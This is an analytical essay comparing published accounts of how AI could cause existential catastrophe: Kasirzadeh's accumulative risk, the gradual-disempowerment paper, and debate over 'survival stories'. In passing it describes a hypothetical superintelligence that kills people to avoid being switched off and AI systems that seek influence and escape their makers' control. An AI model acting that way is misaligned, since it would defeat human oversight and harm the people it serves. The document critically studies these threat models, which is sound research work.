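# Accumulative AI risk and gradual disempowerment: how published accounts specify the path to catastrophe

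## What the two accounts claim and how to judge a causal path

Accumulative AI risk and gradual disempowerment are two accounts, both published in peer-reviewed venues in 2025, of how artificial intelligence could slowly ruin humanity's future. Earlier writing mostly described a sudden event in which one very capable system escapes its makers' control and overpowers everyone else. In the newer accounts, harms build up or humans lose influence over years in which daily life may look fairly normal. People dispute whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe without a sudden takeover, and whether anyone has described the steps in enough detail for a sceptic to check them one at a time. Nobody can settle the first question by experiment, so the accounts have to be judged largely on the quality of the steps they describe.

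### Existential catastrophe and the sudden route to it

The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, defined an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that such a definition covers unrecoverable collapse, permanent stagnation and dystopia as well as extinction. The slow accounts depend on this breadth because humanity could permanently lose its potential even if people survived in large numbers.

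Definitions of existential risk also differ on whose future counts. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2002 article began the academic study of existential risk, wrote of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines. His definition might therefore not cover a world in which people dwindle while machine minds flourish. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, refers only to humanity, so such a world can qualify under her definition.

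Most writers have pictured the catastrophe as abrupt. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord uses "catastrophe" in its usual sense of "a single decisive event", which excludes combinations of events that are bad in total. Kasirzadeh calls the corresponding view of AI risk the decisive hypothesis, which holds that an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence (a system that surpasses human abilities), kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation.

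Her main illustration is a thought experiment that goes back to Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Someone gives a superintelligence the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. People might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, so it kills them, without malice, and uses the matter in their bodies. The story depends on two theses: that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (orthogonality), and that almost any final goal makes it useful to stay in operation and acquire resources (instrumental convergence). If both are true and the machine is too powerful to stop, the path from cause to catastrophe is short.

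Ord's definition cannot by itself rule out a slower path. If "catastrophe" means a decisive event, gradual ruin needs another name, but it is just as bad for the people who suffer it. Kasirzadeh notes that Ord himself has described climate change as a gradual process that adds up "small effects from the choices of everyone in the world".

### Resilience, feedback, thresholds and triggers

The vocabulary of the slow accounts comes largely from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a connected whole affect one another. A bank run illustrates most of these terms. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) uses this example to show how a belief can come true because people act on it. Customers who think their bank is about to fail rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if its finances were sound.

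Suppose the bank owes its depositors 100 million, keeps 10 million in cash, and has the rest out in loans that it cannot call in quickly. A rumour then acts as the trigger, the event that sets off the collapse. Each withdrawal lengthens the queue, and a longer queue frightens more customers into joining it. This is reinforcing feedback, a loop that amplifies the change that started it. A central bank that lends more as the cash runs lower creates balancing feedback, a loop that counteracts the change. (Many authors call these "positive" and "negative" feedback, where "positive" does not mean good.) Without such help, the threshold is 10 million in withdrawals, and the bank shuts if customers demand more than that. Resilience is the capacity to absorb a shock and recover, which here depends on the bank's cash and any outside help it can count on.

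If the bank's cash then shrinks from 10 million to 3 million over several years, a customer at the counter sees no difference. But a rumour that leads depositors to withdraw 5 million, which the bank would once have survived, now closes it. Explaining the failure by the rumour alone would leave out the years of shrinking cash that made the bank vulnerable.

"Threshold" can mean a level beyond which a system changes abruptly, or a level beyond which it never returns to its earlier state. The bank run is an example of only the first, because another bank can take over the closed bank's accounts and the town soon has banking again. An existential catastrophe also has to be irreversible.

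Kasirzadeh finds only reinforcing loops in the paperclip story. More computing power makes the machine more capable, and greater capability wins it more computing power. She sees no check on the machine comparable to the way predators eventually run short of prey. Jedlička disagrees with both accounts published in 2025 about whether societies have checks strong enough to stop a slow decline.

### The two works and what their reviewers assessed

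Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, first circulated her article in 2024, and it appeared in volume 182, issue 7, of *Philosophical Studies* in July 2025. She contrasts the decisive hypothesis with an accumulative one, in which many smaller AI-caused harms weaken society until a triggering event brings about unrecoverable collapse. She argues that manipulation, surveillance and job loss, which researchers have tended to treat as AI ethics issues separate from human extinction, can be early stages of a path to it. She leaves estimating probabilities to other work. Her graph comparing the two kinds of path has a time axis with no units, and she disclaims any specific prediction about timing or severity.

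The other work is *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues (2025). They released a preprint titled *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July, and published it in volume 267 of the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people to function, and that human influence will fade as AI removes that dependence. Kasirzadeh's catastrophe ends in a shock and a collapse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues require neither, because they count the permanent loss of influence as the catastrophe, and it could happen while the economy is still growing.

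Both works passed peer review, which is worth something, though perhaps less than a reader from another field would assume. ICML has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a viewpoint instead of reporting new results. For 2025 it gave reviewers seven criteria: a clear position, support for it, significance, potential for discussion, treatment of alternative views, quality of communication, and context. Support meant clear reasoning, with evidence "where appropriate". Reviewers, who did not know who had written the papers, mainly had to decide whether a compelling position deserved more exposure, and ICML told them they need not agree with it. Each paper had to answer at least one serious opposing view in its main text. None of the criteria covers how likely the events a paper describes are.

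Referees for a philosophy journal ordinarily ask whether the concepts are clear, whether the conclusion follows, whether the author has met the obvious objections, and whether the argument adds to the literature. An article can pass by showing that a certain kind of path is coherent and neglected, but this doesn't test a prediction. A forecast becomes credible when someone states a probability and a date, and others later score the statement against events. Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues gave reviewers such a forecast to assess.

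### Forerunners

Both ideas, the slow loss of control and the shock to a weakened system, appeared in a forum post six years before the peer-reviewed versions. In *What failure looks like* (March 2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a world in which machine learning becomes ever better at achieving what people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, while people get less of what they actually want and human reasoning gradually loses its influence over society's course. He added a second danger, from systems that seek influence and gain it by being useful. A local shock during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could then set off a cascade of automation failures from which nobody can recover.

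Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen borrowed Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that may not be an existential risk itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or hampers the response to one. The usual example is war between great powers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen proposed that AI's already documented effects on power relations and the security of information are risk factors, even without human-level AI. They did not try to weigh these effects against how much AI might reduce other dangers, so the net effect remains open.

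Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a preprint that classifies large-scale harms by who is responsible for them, came closest to a list of steps. They tell the story of a "production web", a group of fully automated companies that trade with one another until they need no human input at all, and then condense it:

1. AI spreads while it benefits its users.
2. Competition leads institutions to hand control to AI, because automated firms work faster and prefer to deal with other automated firms.
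3. People fail to agree on when, and by how much, to slow the process or stop it.
4. The closed loop of companies has no commercial reason to protect human well-being, and in time it does harm.

### Five questions for a causal step

Numbered steps are easier to examine than a story, but numbering does not show how strong the links between them are. To compare the accounts on equal terms, the same five questions, listed below, are applied to every step. The questions were devised for this report, and neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues proposed them or set out to answer them.

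1. What changes? The answer should name something that can rise or fall.
2. What does the change affect?
3. How strongly, and over what period?
4. Under what conditions does the link hold?
5. What observation would count against it?

Climate change is a good test case, partly because Kasirzadeh invokes it. She compares her accumulative path to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor but the total does serious damage. She gives no figures, but climate scientists have them. Burning coal, oil and gas raises the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. The gas warms the Earth's surface by absorbing heat that the ground gives off and sending part of it back down. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in its 2021 assessment, estimated the strength of this effect at about 0.45 °C of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted, with a likely range of 0.27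 to 0.63 °C. The conditions under which this rule holds are also known. It works for carbon dioxide, much of which stays in the air for centuries, but does not work for methane, which breaks down far sooner. Particles from the same chimneys can also hide some of the warming for a while. The explanation could have been proved wrong. If a brighter sun were the cause, the upper atmosphere should warm along with the surface, but measurements show the stratosphere cooling while the surface warms, as expected if greenhouse gases were responsible.

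That step is specified, but it is only the start of a path to catastrophe, and the later steps are specified much less precisely. No one has a comparable figure for the path from a warmer planet, through failed harvests, migration and war, to the collapse of a civilisation. The comparison with greenhouse gases therefore supports the general idea that small contributions can add up to a large change. It gives much less support to the claim that a society under growing strain will eventually collapse and not recover, which is the claim an accumulative account of AI risk most depends on.

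Critch and Russell's step about competition is less fully specified than the physics. They say what changes (the share of decisions that machines make), what this affects (people's control over institutions), and under what condition (competitive pressure for speed). But they do not estimate how much faster an automated firm must be before its rivals have to follow, or how long the handover takes. They also do not name an observation that would count against the step. One example would be industries in which firms with human managers hold their market share, year after year, against automated competitors.

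A step that fails some of the questions may still be true. Social science seldom produces estimates as precise as degrees of warming per trillion tonnes emitted, and it would be unreasonable to demand them here. Often the most one can ask for is a direction, a rough size and a case that would count against the claim. Answering all five questions makes an account easier to refute, but it does not make it more probable. Christiano remarked that any precise vision of catastrophe "will necessarily be highly unlikely", since every added detail is one more thing that has to come true.

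## The accumulative view: many smaller harms weaken society until a shock breaks it

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is true only if harms from AI add up faster than society repairs them, the accumulated harm leaves society less able to absorb shocks, and a triggering event could then break society permanently. She compares the process to the accumulation of greenhouse gases and to the growth of nuclear arsenals, in which each new warhead makes a catastrophic war slightly more likely. She draws the path as a zigzag line because she expects society to recover from some disruptions while becoming more fragile overall.

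### From a small fault to a sudden failure

Kasirzadeh takes her method from systems analysis. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy pioneered the field, and the engineer Jay Forrester and the environmental scientist Donella Meadows later developed it. A system in this sense has components that affect one another and a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. Kasirzadeh follows a disturbance through such a system in four stages.

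The process starts with a small fault, such as a software bug in one AI model. The fault spreads to systems that depend on that model. Models that share its training data inherit corrupted data, and programs that use its output act on its mistakes. The effects grow as they spread. With AI, this can happen through reinforcing feedback, as in the bank run, or through an error cascade, in which each system builds on the flawed output of the one before and enlarges the error. Finally, the network crosses a threshold and changes abruptly, as a glass under rising pressure holds and then shatters.

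This is the best-supported part of her argument. She cites research on algorithmic trading, on the large blackouts of 2003 in North America and Europe, and on tipping points in the climate. She also cites *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev and colleagues, 2010), which models two networks that depend on each other to function. Its example is the Italian blackout of September 2003, when power station shutdowns disabled parts of the communications network that helped control the grid, causing more stations to fail. In the model, such a pair can collapse all at once after a loss that either network alone would survive, though damaged.

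Engineers can say which power station feeds which exchange, but nobody has such a map for public trust or democratic institutions, so the research on grids shows that the four-stage pattern exists but not that societies follow it. Italy also had its electricity back within about a day, so the blackout, like the bank run, is an example of abrupt but not irreversible change.

### Loops within the economy, politics and the armed forces

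Kasirzadeh divides the world into many subsystems and discusses the economic, political and military ones. In the economy, AI takes over routine cognitive tasks, especially in middle-skilled service work, while automated trading and risk assessment change how capital markets behave. The gains go mainly to people who already have the resources to adapt, which increases inequality. She refers readers to economists who disagree about how large these effects are.

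Kasirzadeh's clearest feedback loop is political. A government increases surveillance, citizens resist, the government responds with more surveillance and control, and democratic institutions weaken. This loop depends on governments responding to resistance with more control, but sometimes they reduce it instead. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and in 2015 Congress voted to end the programme. Kasirzadeh does not specify the conditions under which each outcome occurs, and Jedlička extends this criticism to her whole account.

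Her own sources raise another difficulty. She cites studies in which people censor themselves when they think someone may be watching. But if people fall silent, the government has no resistance to respond to. Surveillance might well damage democracy by silencing people, but that mechanism would differ from the loop and have different warning signs.

Kasirzadeh treats the military subsystem most briefly. Armed forces build AI into their strategies, and their demands influence which technologies developers pursue and how power shifts between states. She expects feedback loops here too, but does not trace one from start to finish. She insists that the three subsystems affect one another, so a change in the labour market, for example, can become a political problem and then a military one.

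### The "perfect storm MISTER" scenario

To show the parts working together, Kasirzadeh tells a story set in 2040 called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. She chose these harms from a longer list of social risks because she thinks they could damage whole systems, though she accepts that many others on the list could not. In the story, AI agents run homes and factories, personal assistants serve as advisers and companions, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data over the internet.

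The scenario begins with manipulation. Fabricated video and personalised propaganda have polluted public information so badly that reasoned debate is nearly impossible. AI assistants constantly pressure people to change their opinions and adjust to how each person responds, and every successful manipulation makes the next one easier. Kasirzadeh cites research on recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see next, including her own work on systems that could learn to change users' preferences. That research supports the idea that software can influence choices, but it does not measure how much influence would make public debate fail.

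Kasirzadeh's story includes three kinds of insecurity threat. Criminals hijack household devices and link them into botnets, which flood power grids and communication systems with traffic. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to design more infectious and deadly pathogens. And people can no longer check what is true, even in messages that seem to come from friends. For the biological threat, she cites an experiment in which the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals examined whether its drug-discovery software could design toxic compounds resembling the nerve agent VX. But she describes the danger as coming from machine learning combined with specialised knowledge of chemistry or toxicology, which the laboratories in her story lack.

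Surveillance and the erosion of trust are the harms best supported by recorded events. Kasirzadeh mentions the phone-hacking of opposition politicians in Greece, the use of Pegasus spyware against civil society in Poland, and qualitative research on self-censorship in Uganda and Zimbabwe. She extrapolates from such cases to a world in which democracies and authoritarian states watch their citizens in much the same way. This surveillance leads to rights infringements: routine breaches of privacy, fear of expressing dissent, and discriminatory profiling that nobody has to justify.

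In the economic part of the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs by 2040, and the hoped-for new jobs have not arrived in large numbers. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Kasirzadeh gives no source for either figure, and both are best read as stipulations rather than estimates. Governments have tried a universal basic income, but political obstacles and corporate resistance to taxes have kept it too small. Her only reference for this is a 2016 piece by the Danish politician Ida Auken, which imagines life in a city in 2030 and is not a study of basic income. The world economy has also split into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs with separate technologies and currencies, and automated trading makes markets unstable.

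These harms are a long way from "smaller, lower-severity disruptions". US unemployment peaked at about a quarter of the workforce in the Great Depression. The *World Inequality Report 2022* put the wealth share of the richest 1% at 38%, so a group one-tenth that size holds nearly twice as much in the story. A society in this state would already be in severe crisis before any trigger. The collapse then unfolds as follows:

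1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity.
2. Financial markets, already unstable because of AI-driven manipulation, collapse.
3. The economic damage brings protests and riots.
4. Distrust, which years of disinformation have spread, divides people and hampers efforts to restore order.
5. Errors in AI systems that were minor in normal times become serious and spread to healthcare and communications.
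6. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response.
7. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, possibly with AI weapons that no law restrains.

Kasirzadeh cites no evidence within this sequence. Some steps hardly need it, since such a long, widespread blackout would surely damage any economy. The step from domestic crisis to larger wars is less obvious, because a government that cannot power its hospitals may be neither able nor willing to attack a neighbour. Her references support parts of the build-up to the attack, but the claim that the result is existential depends on what happens afterwards.

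### How the path differs from a takeover, and what it connects

Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative pathway with the decisive one in three respects.

| | Decisive pathway | Accumulative pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the disturbance | One superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| Spread | Rapidly, through every significant subsystem | Along particular routes, through clusters of subsystems |
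| Development | Immediate acceleration in one direction | Interacting disruptions that gradually lower resilience |

All three contrasts concern the route to catastrophe. The two pathways do not differ in how sudden or severe the final collapse is, because the MISTER story also ends in an abrupt event on a vast scale. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) accept this overlap, noting that a slow trajectory can include recognisable incidents and that accumulated effects can contribute to a later catastrophe. They therefore treat events and trajectories as compatible ways of examining risk.

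Kasirzadeh wants to end the division between AI ethics and existential risk. As an example of this division, she cites a 2023 interview in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that his worries about existential risk were different from the ethical concerns of the researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not regard as existentially serious. She thinks a regulator who handles each social harm separately may miss how the harms combine, so she recommends two layers of governance. A central authority would oversee the most advanced AI development, while a network of bodies, each monitoring one sector, would share data on emerging patterns, as financial regulators do when they watch for risks to the whole banking system.

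Other researchers have taken up the idea. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses it to argue that AI safety should include declining shared prosperity and impaired learning, because they could feed polarisation and lead to "catastrophic transitions". Li and colleagues borrow the term "accumulative" for harms that develop through repeated conversations with AI systems, such as an assistant that keeps confirming a user's suspicion that other people cannot be trusted. They do not claim that such harms are as severe as existential threats, and they warn that repeated use is not harmful in itself. A reader can accept this weaker version without believing that society will collapse. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version, which she calls accumulative catastrophic risk. But social harms pose an existential risk only if they can add up to permanent ruin. If they cannot,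 surveillance and mass unemployment still matter for the reasons that ethicists had already given.

### Would the same attack ruin a resilient society?

Kasirzadeh writes that once the important systems are fragile, "a modest perturbation could trigger cascading failures". Her hypothesis is distinctive because it attributes the collapse to this fragility and allows almost any shock to set it off. Yet the shock in her scenario is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, which may be large enough to ruin even a society that AI had not weakened.

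A little notation makes the problem plain. Let *S* be the size of the shock and *R* the largest shock that society can absorb, and suppose that society collapses when *S* is greater than *R*. Years of AI-caused harm reduce *R* from an initial value *R*₀ to a lower value *R*₁. The harm makes the difference between survival and collapse only if the shock falls between the two values:

*R*₁ < *S* ≤ *R*₀

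A shock below *R*₁ does not cause collapse even after the weakening, while a shock above *R*₀ causes it with or without the weakening. The bank run fits the formula, with *R*₀ at 10 million, *R*₁ at 3 million and *S* at 5 million. If customers had demanded 50 million, the bank would have failed even with its original 10 million, so the decline in its cash would not explain the failure.

Whether the attack on three continents exceeds *R*₀ depends largely on how long the power stays off, and Kasirzadeh gives no duration. In July 2012 a grid failure in India cut off power to an area with more than 600 million inhabitants, but operators restored it within about a day and the country recovered. Manufacturers can need a year or more to build a large replacement transformer, so an outage could last months, while hospitals and waterworks usually store fuel for only a few days. Even a healthy society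 might not survive months without power on three continents at once, at least not in recognisable form.

Kasirzadeh could reply that the accumulated harms themselves produce the trigger, since she calls the attack "a culmination of the escalating cybersecurity threats". Hijacked household devices became botnets, the botnets grew more capable, and eventually someone could attack three continents at once. On this reading, the accumulated harms raise *S* as well as lowering *R*. The reply is reasonable, but it changes the hypothesis. If the main effect of the build-up is to produce a weapon powerful enough to break a healthy society, the final event resembles the decisive pathway, with a botnet and its operators in place of a superintelligence.

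The accumulated harms still matter after the power fails. Distrust slows the repair of order, and governments that have spent years in rival blocs cannot coordinate. A resilient society might stop the sequence at either point, in which case the accumulated harms would determine whether a terrible year became something worse. To show this, Kasirzadeh would need two more scenarios, one in which the same attack hits a society free of the MISTER harms, and one in which a modest trigger, perhaps a two-day regional blackout, hits the damaged world of 2040. If the healthy society recovered and the damaged one collapsed after the small blackout, the scenarios would illustrate the hypothesis. She describes only an enormous shock to a damaged society, which cannot show whether the shock or the earlier damage was responsible for the catastrophe.

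Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her model is useless for assessing risk because nobody can track so many small disruptions. She answers that the complexity is an advantage, because it reflects the world better than the paperclip story does and directs attention to what authorities should monitor. She proposes computer simulations of how the risks interact. A simulation could also vary the shock and the prior damage separately to compare their effects. Until someone builds one, the complexity makes her account more realistic in outline but harder to refute, and she leaves the setting of critical thresholds to later work. She concludes that there is "no inherent reason" to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. She may be right, but the two might be equally plausible only because neither has much evidence behind it.

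### Could a collapsed world recover?

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without causing human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. She replies that no earlier civilisation was as tightly connected as the present one. COVID-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies, supply chains and daily life everywhere, and MISTER describes a collapse that would spread in the same way.

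This answers part of the objection, because it gives a good reason to think that a modern collapse could become worldwide, which no ancient collapse was. But a worldwide event can still end, as COVID-19 itself shows. The world economy shrank in 2020 and grew past its earlier size in 2021. The world also had vaccines within a year of the outbreak, partly because the same international connections that spread the virus let laboratories in different countries share data and supplies.

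A better argument for Kasirzadeh's conclusion is that a global collapse would remove one important means of recovery, help from outside, and would probably make the dark period that followed longer. When the palace states of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks lost the art of writing. They regained it some four centuries later by adapting the letters of the Phoenicians, a people across the sea whose literate culture had survived.

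Survivors would still have other means of rebuilding, including books, tools, seeds and a great deal of salvageable metal, and they would know that electricity and vaccines are possible. Kasirzadeh does not identify anything they would need and could not replace, or anything that would keep stopping them, so she does not show that they could never rebuild. At the end of the MISTER story she writes that recovery is "extremely challenging" and speaks of "the potential for irreversible collapse", which is weaker than the unrecoverable collapse in her hypothesis. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) does devote a section to the step from a catastrophe to an existential outcome.

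Recovery also depends on factors other than the severity of the shock. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which models how civilisations collapse and rebuild, uses one parameter for the fraction that survives a collapse and another for the delay before recovery. Preparation can improve both. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Norwegian Arctic holds over a million seed samples, preserving crops that survivors would need, and stores of essential knowledge could shorten the delay. A society might therefore become more vulnerable to collapse even as it becomes better able to recover. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis uses "resilience" for both the ability to withstand shocks and the ability to recover from them, but the MISTER harms mostly concern the ability to withstand shocks, and a loss is permanent only if recovery fails too.

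### An exchange over "survival stories"

The distinction between decisive and accumulative risk soon had consequences for another argument, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, estimate the probability that AI destroys humanity by asking how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
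- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Under alignment, AI becomes extremely powerful but has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- Under oversight, people reliably detect and disable the systems that have the goal of doing so.

Each of the four ways to survive is a layer of protection, and one working layer is enough, so the chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail. If each layer had, to pick an arbitrary figure, a 50% chance of failing once the layers before it had failed, the chance of destruction would be one in sixteen, or about 6%. Hawthorne and his co-authors consider the next few thousand years, and they count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as failures to survive. They set aside how the destruction would happen, whether by a virus, weapons or gradual economic disempowerment.

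Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, argues that the question cannot be set aside, because a technical plateau would protect against a superintelligence but not against accumulation. (Her comment on Cappelen and colleagues has an earlier date than their paper because the copy they posted online is from January 2026.) If AI research hit a barrier and the systems never became more powerful, companies and governments could still install existing systems throughout the economy, politics and the armed forces, and society could still grow fragile. The point seems to apply to oversight too, although Vredenburgh does not work this out. Oversight catches systems that aim to destroy humanity, but the harms in MISTER can occur without such a system.

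Vredenburgh also worries that a system slowly losing resilience may have no accidents to learn from. This matters for the cultural plateau because Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to win support for a ban, as accidents at nuclear power stations turned people against nuclear power. Vredenburgh gives the example of banks, which held less and less cash over decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failures prompted stricter rules until reserves had fallen past a tipping point. She recommends testing the resilience of the whole system, as central banks have done since the financial crisis with stress tests, which estimate how banks would fare in a sudden downturn.

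Her bank example illustrates the accumulative hypothesis better than MISTER does, because the weakness builds up unseen and explains why the eventual shock does so much damage. In MISTER, by contrast, people have lost nearly 40% of the old jobs and lived through repeated attacks on infrastructure, so they would have many accidents around which to organise a ban.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model already covers slow risks. They would not call it a technical plateau if fairly weak AI systems led to human extinction over hundreds of years, because those systems would have proved powerful enough to cause extinction. This keeps the four categories intact, but a technical plateau now requires that AI never becomes capable of ruining humanity by any route, however slow. Evidence that superintelligence is scientifically out of reach would no longer establish that this layer of protection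 holds, and anyone who had relied on such evidence should lower their estimate of humanity's chance of survival.

Cappelen and colleagues also note that a catastrophe's speed doesn't determine its outcome. A sudden nuclear war could leave survivors in lasting misery, and AI systems could gather power slowly before killing everyone at once. They are responding to Vredenburgh, who wants to count a future of very low human well-being as an existential catastrophe. They agree that their definition left this out, but they doubt that it is likely. An AI in control of humanity would apparently have to intend such an outcome, and an AI competing with people for resources would seem to have little reason to stop at reducing them to subsistence. This answer works much better for a single AI with a plan than for an accumulative path, on which people could become poor because markets, public services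 and governments had stopped functioning, without anyone intending it.

The last disagreement concerns the precautionary principle, which in Vredenburgh's rough version forbids policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. She doubts that it would lead to a ban. Each new use of AI adds a tiny risk and brings a real benefit, so a regulator who judges the uses one by one will approve them all. A regulator who judges them together might forbid them, and the principle does not settle which approach is right. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a description of politics, and add that a European ban would achieve little while the United States and China carried on, but they deny that the principle itself is defective. They argue that this year's development makes next year's more likely and harder to reverse, so part of the later risk should be counted in the present decision. They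 also argue that if the total risk keeps rising, it must eventually pass whatever limit the principle sets.

Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of catastrophe and each year of deployment adds 0.1 percentage points. No single year comes near the limit, but the total reaches it after ten years. Cappelen and colleagues' logic holds, provided that the risk keeps growing and does not level off below the limit. But to apply the rule, a regulator would need an estimate of how much risk each year adds, and neither Kasirzadeh nor Vredenburgh supplies one.

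## The gradual disempowerment view: people lose influence as institutions stop needing them

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes firms, audiences and governments replacing people with AI one role at a time, for ordinary commercial and administrative reasons. No AI system has to seek power or conspire with another. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues have to show that institutions would stop serving people once they could manage without them, whereas Kasirzadeh has to explain why a weakened society would break and never recover. If institutions serve people mainly because they need them, capable AI is dangerous even when every system does what its owner asks, but the danger is much smaller if law, habit or sympathy would keep institutions serving people anyway.

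### Six claims and what connects them

Kulveit and colleagues number their claims but do not say which rest on which. Shortened, and with a likely role for each in brackets, they are:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments are fairly well aligned with people, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so. (Premise)
2. Two things keep them aligned: deliberate human action, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought. (Premise)
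3. If the systems come to rely less on people, people will be less able to align them by either means, and the systems might drift away from what people want. (Inferred from the first two)
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. (Premise)
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate misalignment in the rest. (Premise)
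6. If the systems become increasingly misaligned, especially together, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed and protect themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe. (Conclusion)

Kulveit and colleagues call a system "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies what people want, individually or collectively, and they apply the term to societies as well as software. They don't claim that today's economies and states are just or that they satisfy everyone, and they mention human trafficking as an industry that human demand sustains.

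"Gradual Disempowerment" calls alignment explicit when it comes from deliberate action, as when voters who want a cleaner river elect a council that promises to fine polluters. Implicit alignment needs no such intention. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas all earn money by supplying it, and because the buyer earns money by doing work that others need. Henry Ford's workers also got what they wanted because his factory couldn't run without them. In 1914 he roughly doubled their pay to five dollars a day, largely because so many were quitting that he struggled to staff his assembly line.

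Needing people has never guaranteed that a government treats them well. States that relied on human workers and soldiers have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. According to Kulveit and colleagues, reliance still limits how badly a system can treat people, because one that fails to support basic human needs eventually collapses. They add that the importance of the implicit alignment this reliance creates is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence". That is a fair explanation of why people overlook it, but it also means that nobody can compare a society that needs its people with one that doesn't. States that live on oil revenue are the closest example of the second kind, but only a partial one.

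The step from less reliance to less alignment is conditional, and none of the six claims states that economies and states will in fact rely less on people. Kulveit and colleagues defend that assumption separately, by describing the incentives to adopt AI in each system. The step also assumes that explicit influence is not enough by itself to keep these systems aligned. This is plausible for some kinds of influence. Strikes and boycotts put pressure on a company only if it needs the strikers' labor or the boycotters' money. Elections are less clear, because losing parties usually leave office without anyone threatening to stop work.

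The conclusion also has a problem, because the argument infers misalignment from lost influence and then lost influence from misalignment, though either can occur without the other. Alignment concerns whether people get what they want, while disempowerment concerns whether they can influence outcomes. The residents of an excellent nursing home may get nearly everything they want and decide very little. Read charitably, the argument describes reinforcing feedback, in which a government that neglects people also stops listening to them and can then neglect them further. But such feedback can fade before people lose all their influence. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence on a scale from 0 to 100, and each loss causes a further loss half as large. The losses run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 20. If each loss instead causes another at least as large, influence falls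 to zero. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate which case applies.

"Gradual Disempowerment" presents the steps in its argument as possibilities. Systems that rely less on people "might" drift, AI "may" follow bad incentives more effectively, and misalignment in one system "can" worsen it in others. The stronger phrase "would likely" appears only in the conclusion, where it depends on the systems already becoming increasingly misaligned. These statements support the view that people might lose their influence, but the executive summary calls the risk "substantial", which would require some estimate of how likely the initial drift is.

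### From the preprint to the proceedings

Kulveit and colleagues shortened the paper to 11 pages for ICML and changed some of the wording. The preprint's subtitle, *Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development*, only named the topic, whereas the new title states that humanity faces the risk.

One change in the abstract affects the fourth claim. The preprint's abstract says that AI may more aggressively pursue outcomes people do not want "to the extent that" societal systems reward them. The proceedings abstract drops this condition and says that AI may amplify "existing misalignments". The dropped phrase at least suggested that the size of the effect depends on how much of the economy rewards harm. The new wording implies only that some misalignments exist, which few people would deny, since factories still profit from pollution.

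The proceedings abstract also uses the word "preferences" to describe what AI should be aligned with, where the preprint's abstract uses "interests". The new word fits the definition of alignment better, but it makes the argument harder to apply to some harms. A smoker prefers to smoke even though it is against their interests. Similarly, if people cannot stop watching AI-generated video, the video satisfies the preferences revealed by their behaviour, so it might count as aligned.

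The lay summary on the conference website repeats the preprint's executive summary almost word for word, including the phrase "human interests". In the lay summary, Kulveit and colleagues make two strong claims that appear in neither abstract. They say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that it could plausibly lead to human extinction.

### The economy

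Most of what a modern economy produces is made by people for other people, so firms depend on what people can do and what they will pay for. Earlier machines did not change this because they took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people still had to know what to weave or calculate. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, expect AI to take over that part of the work too, which would leave displaced workers without more complex roles to move into. They give four reasons why firms would replace workers with AI.

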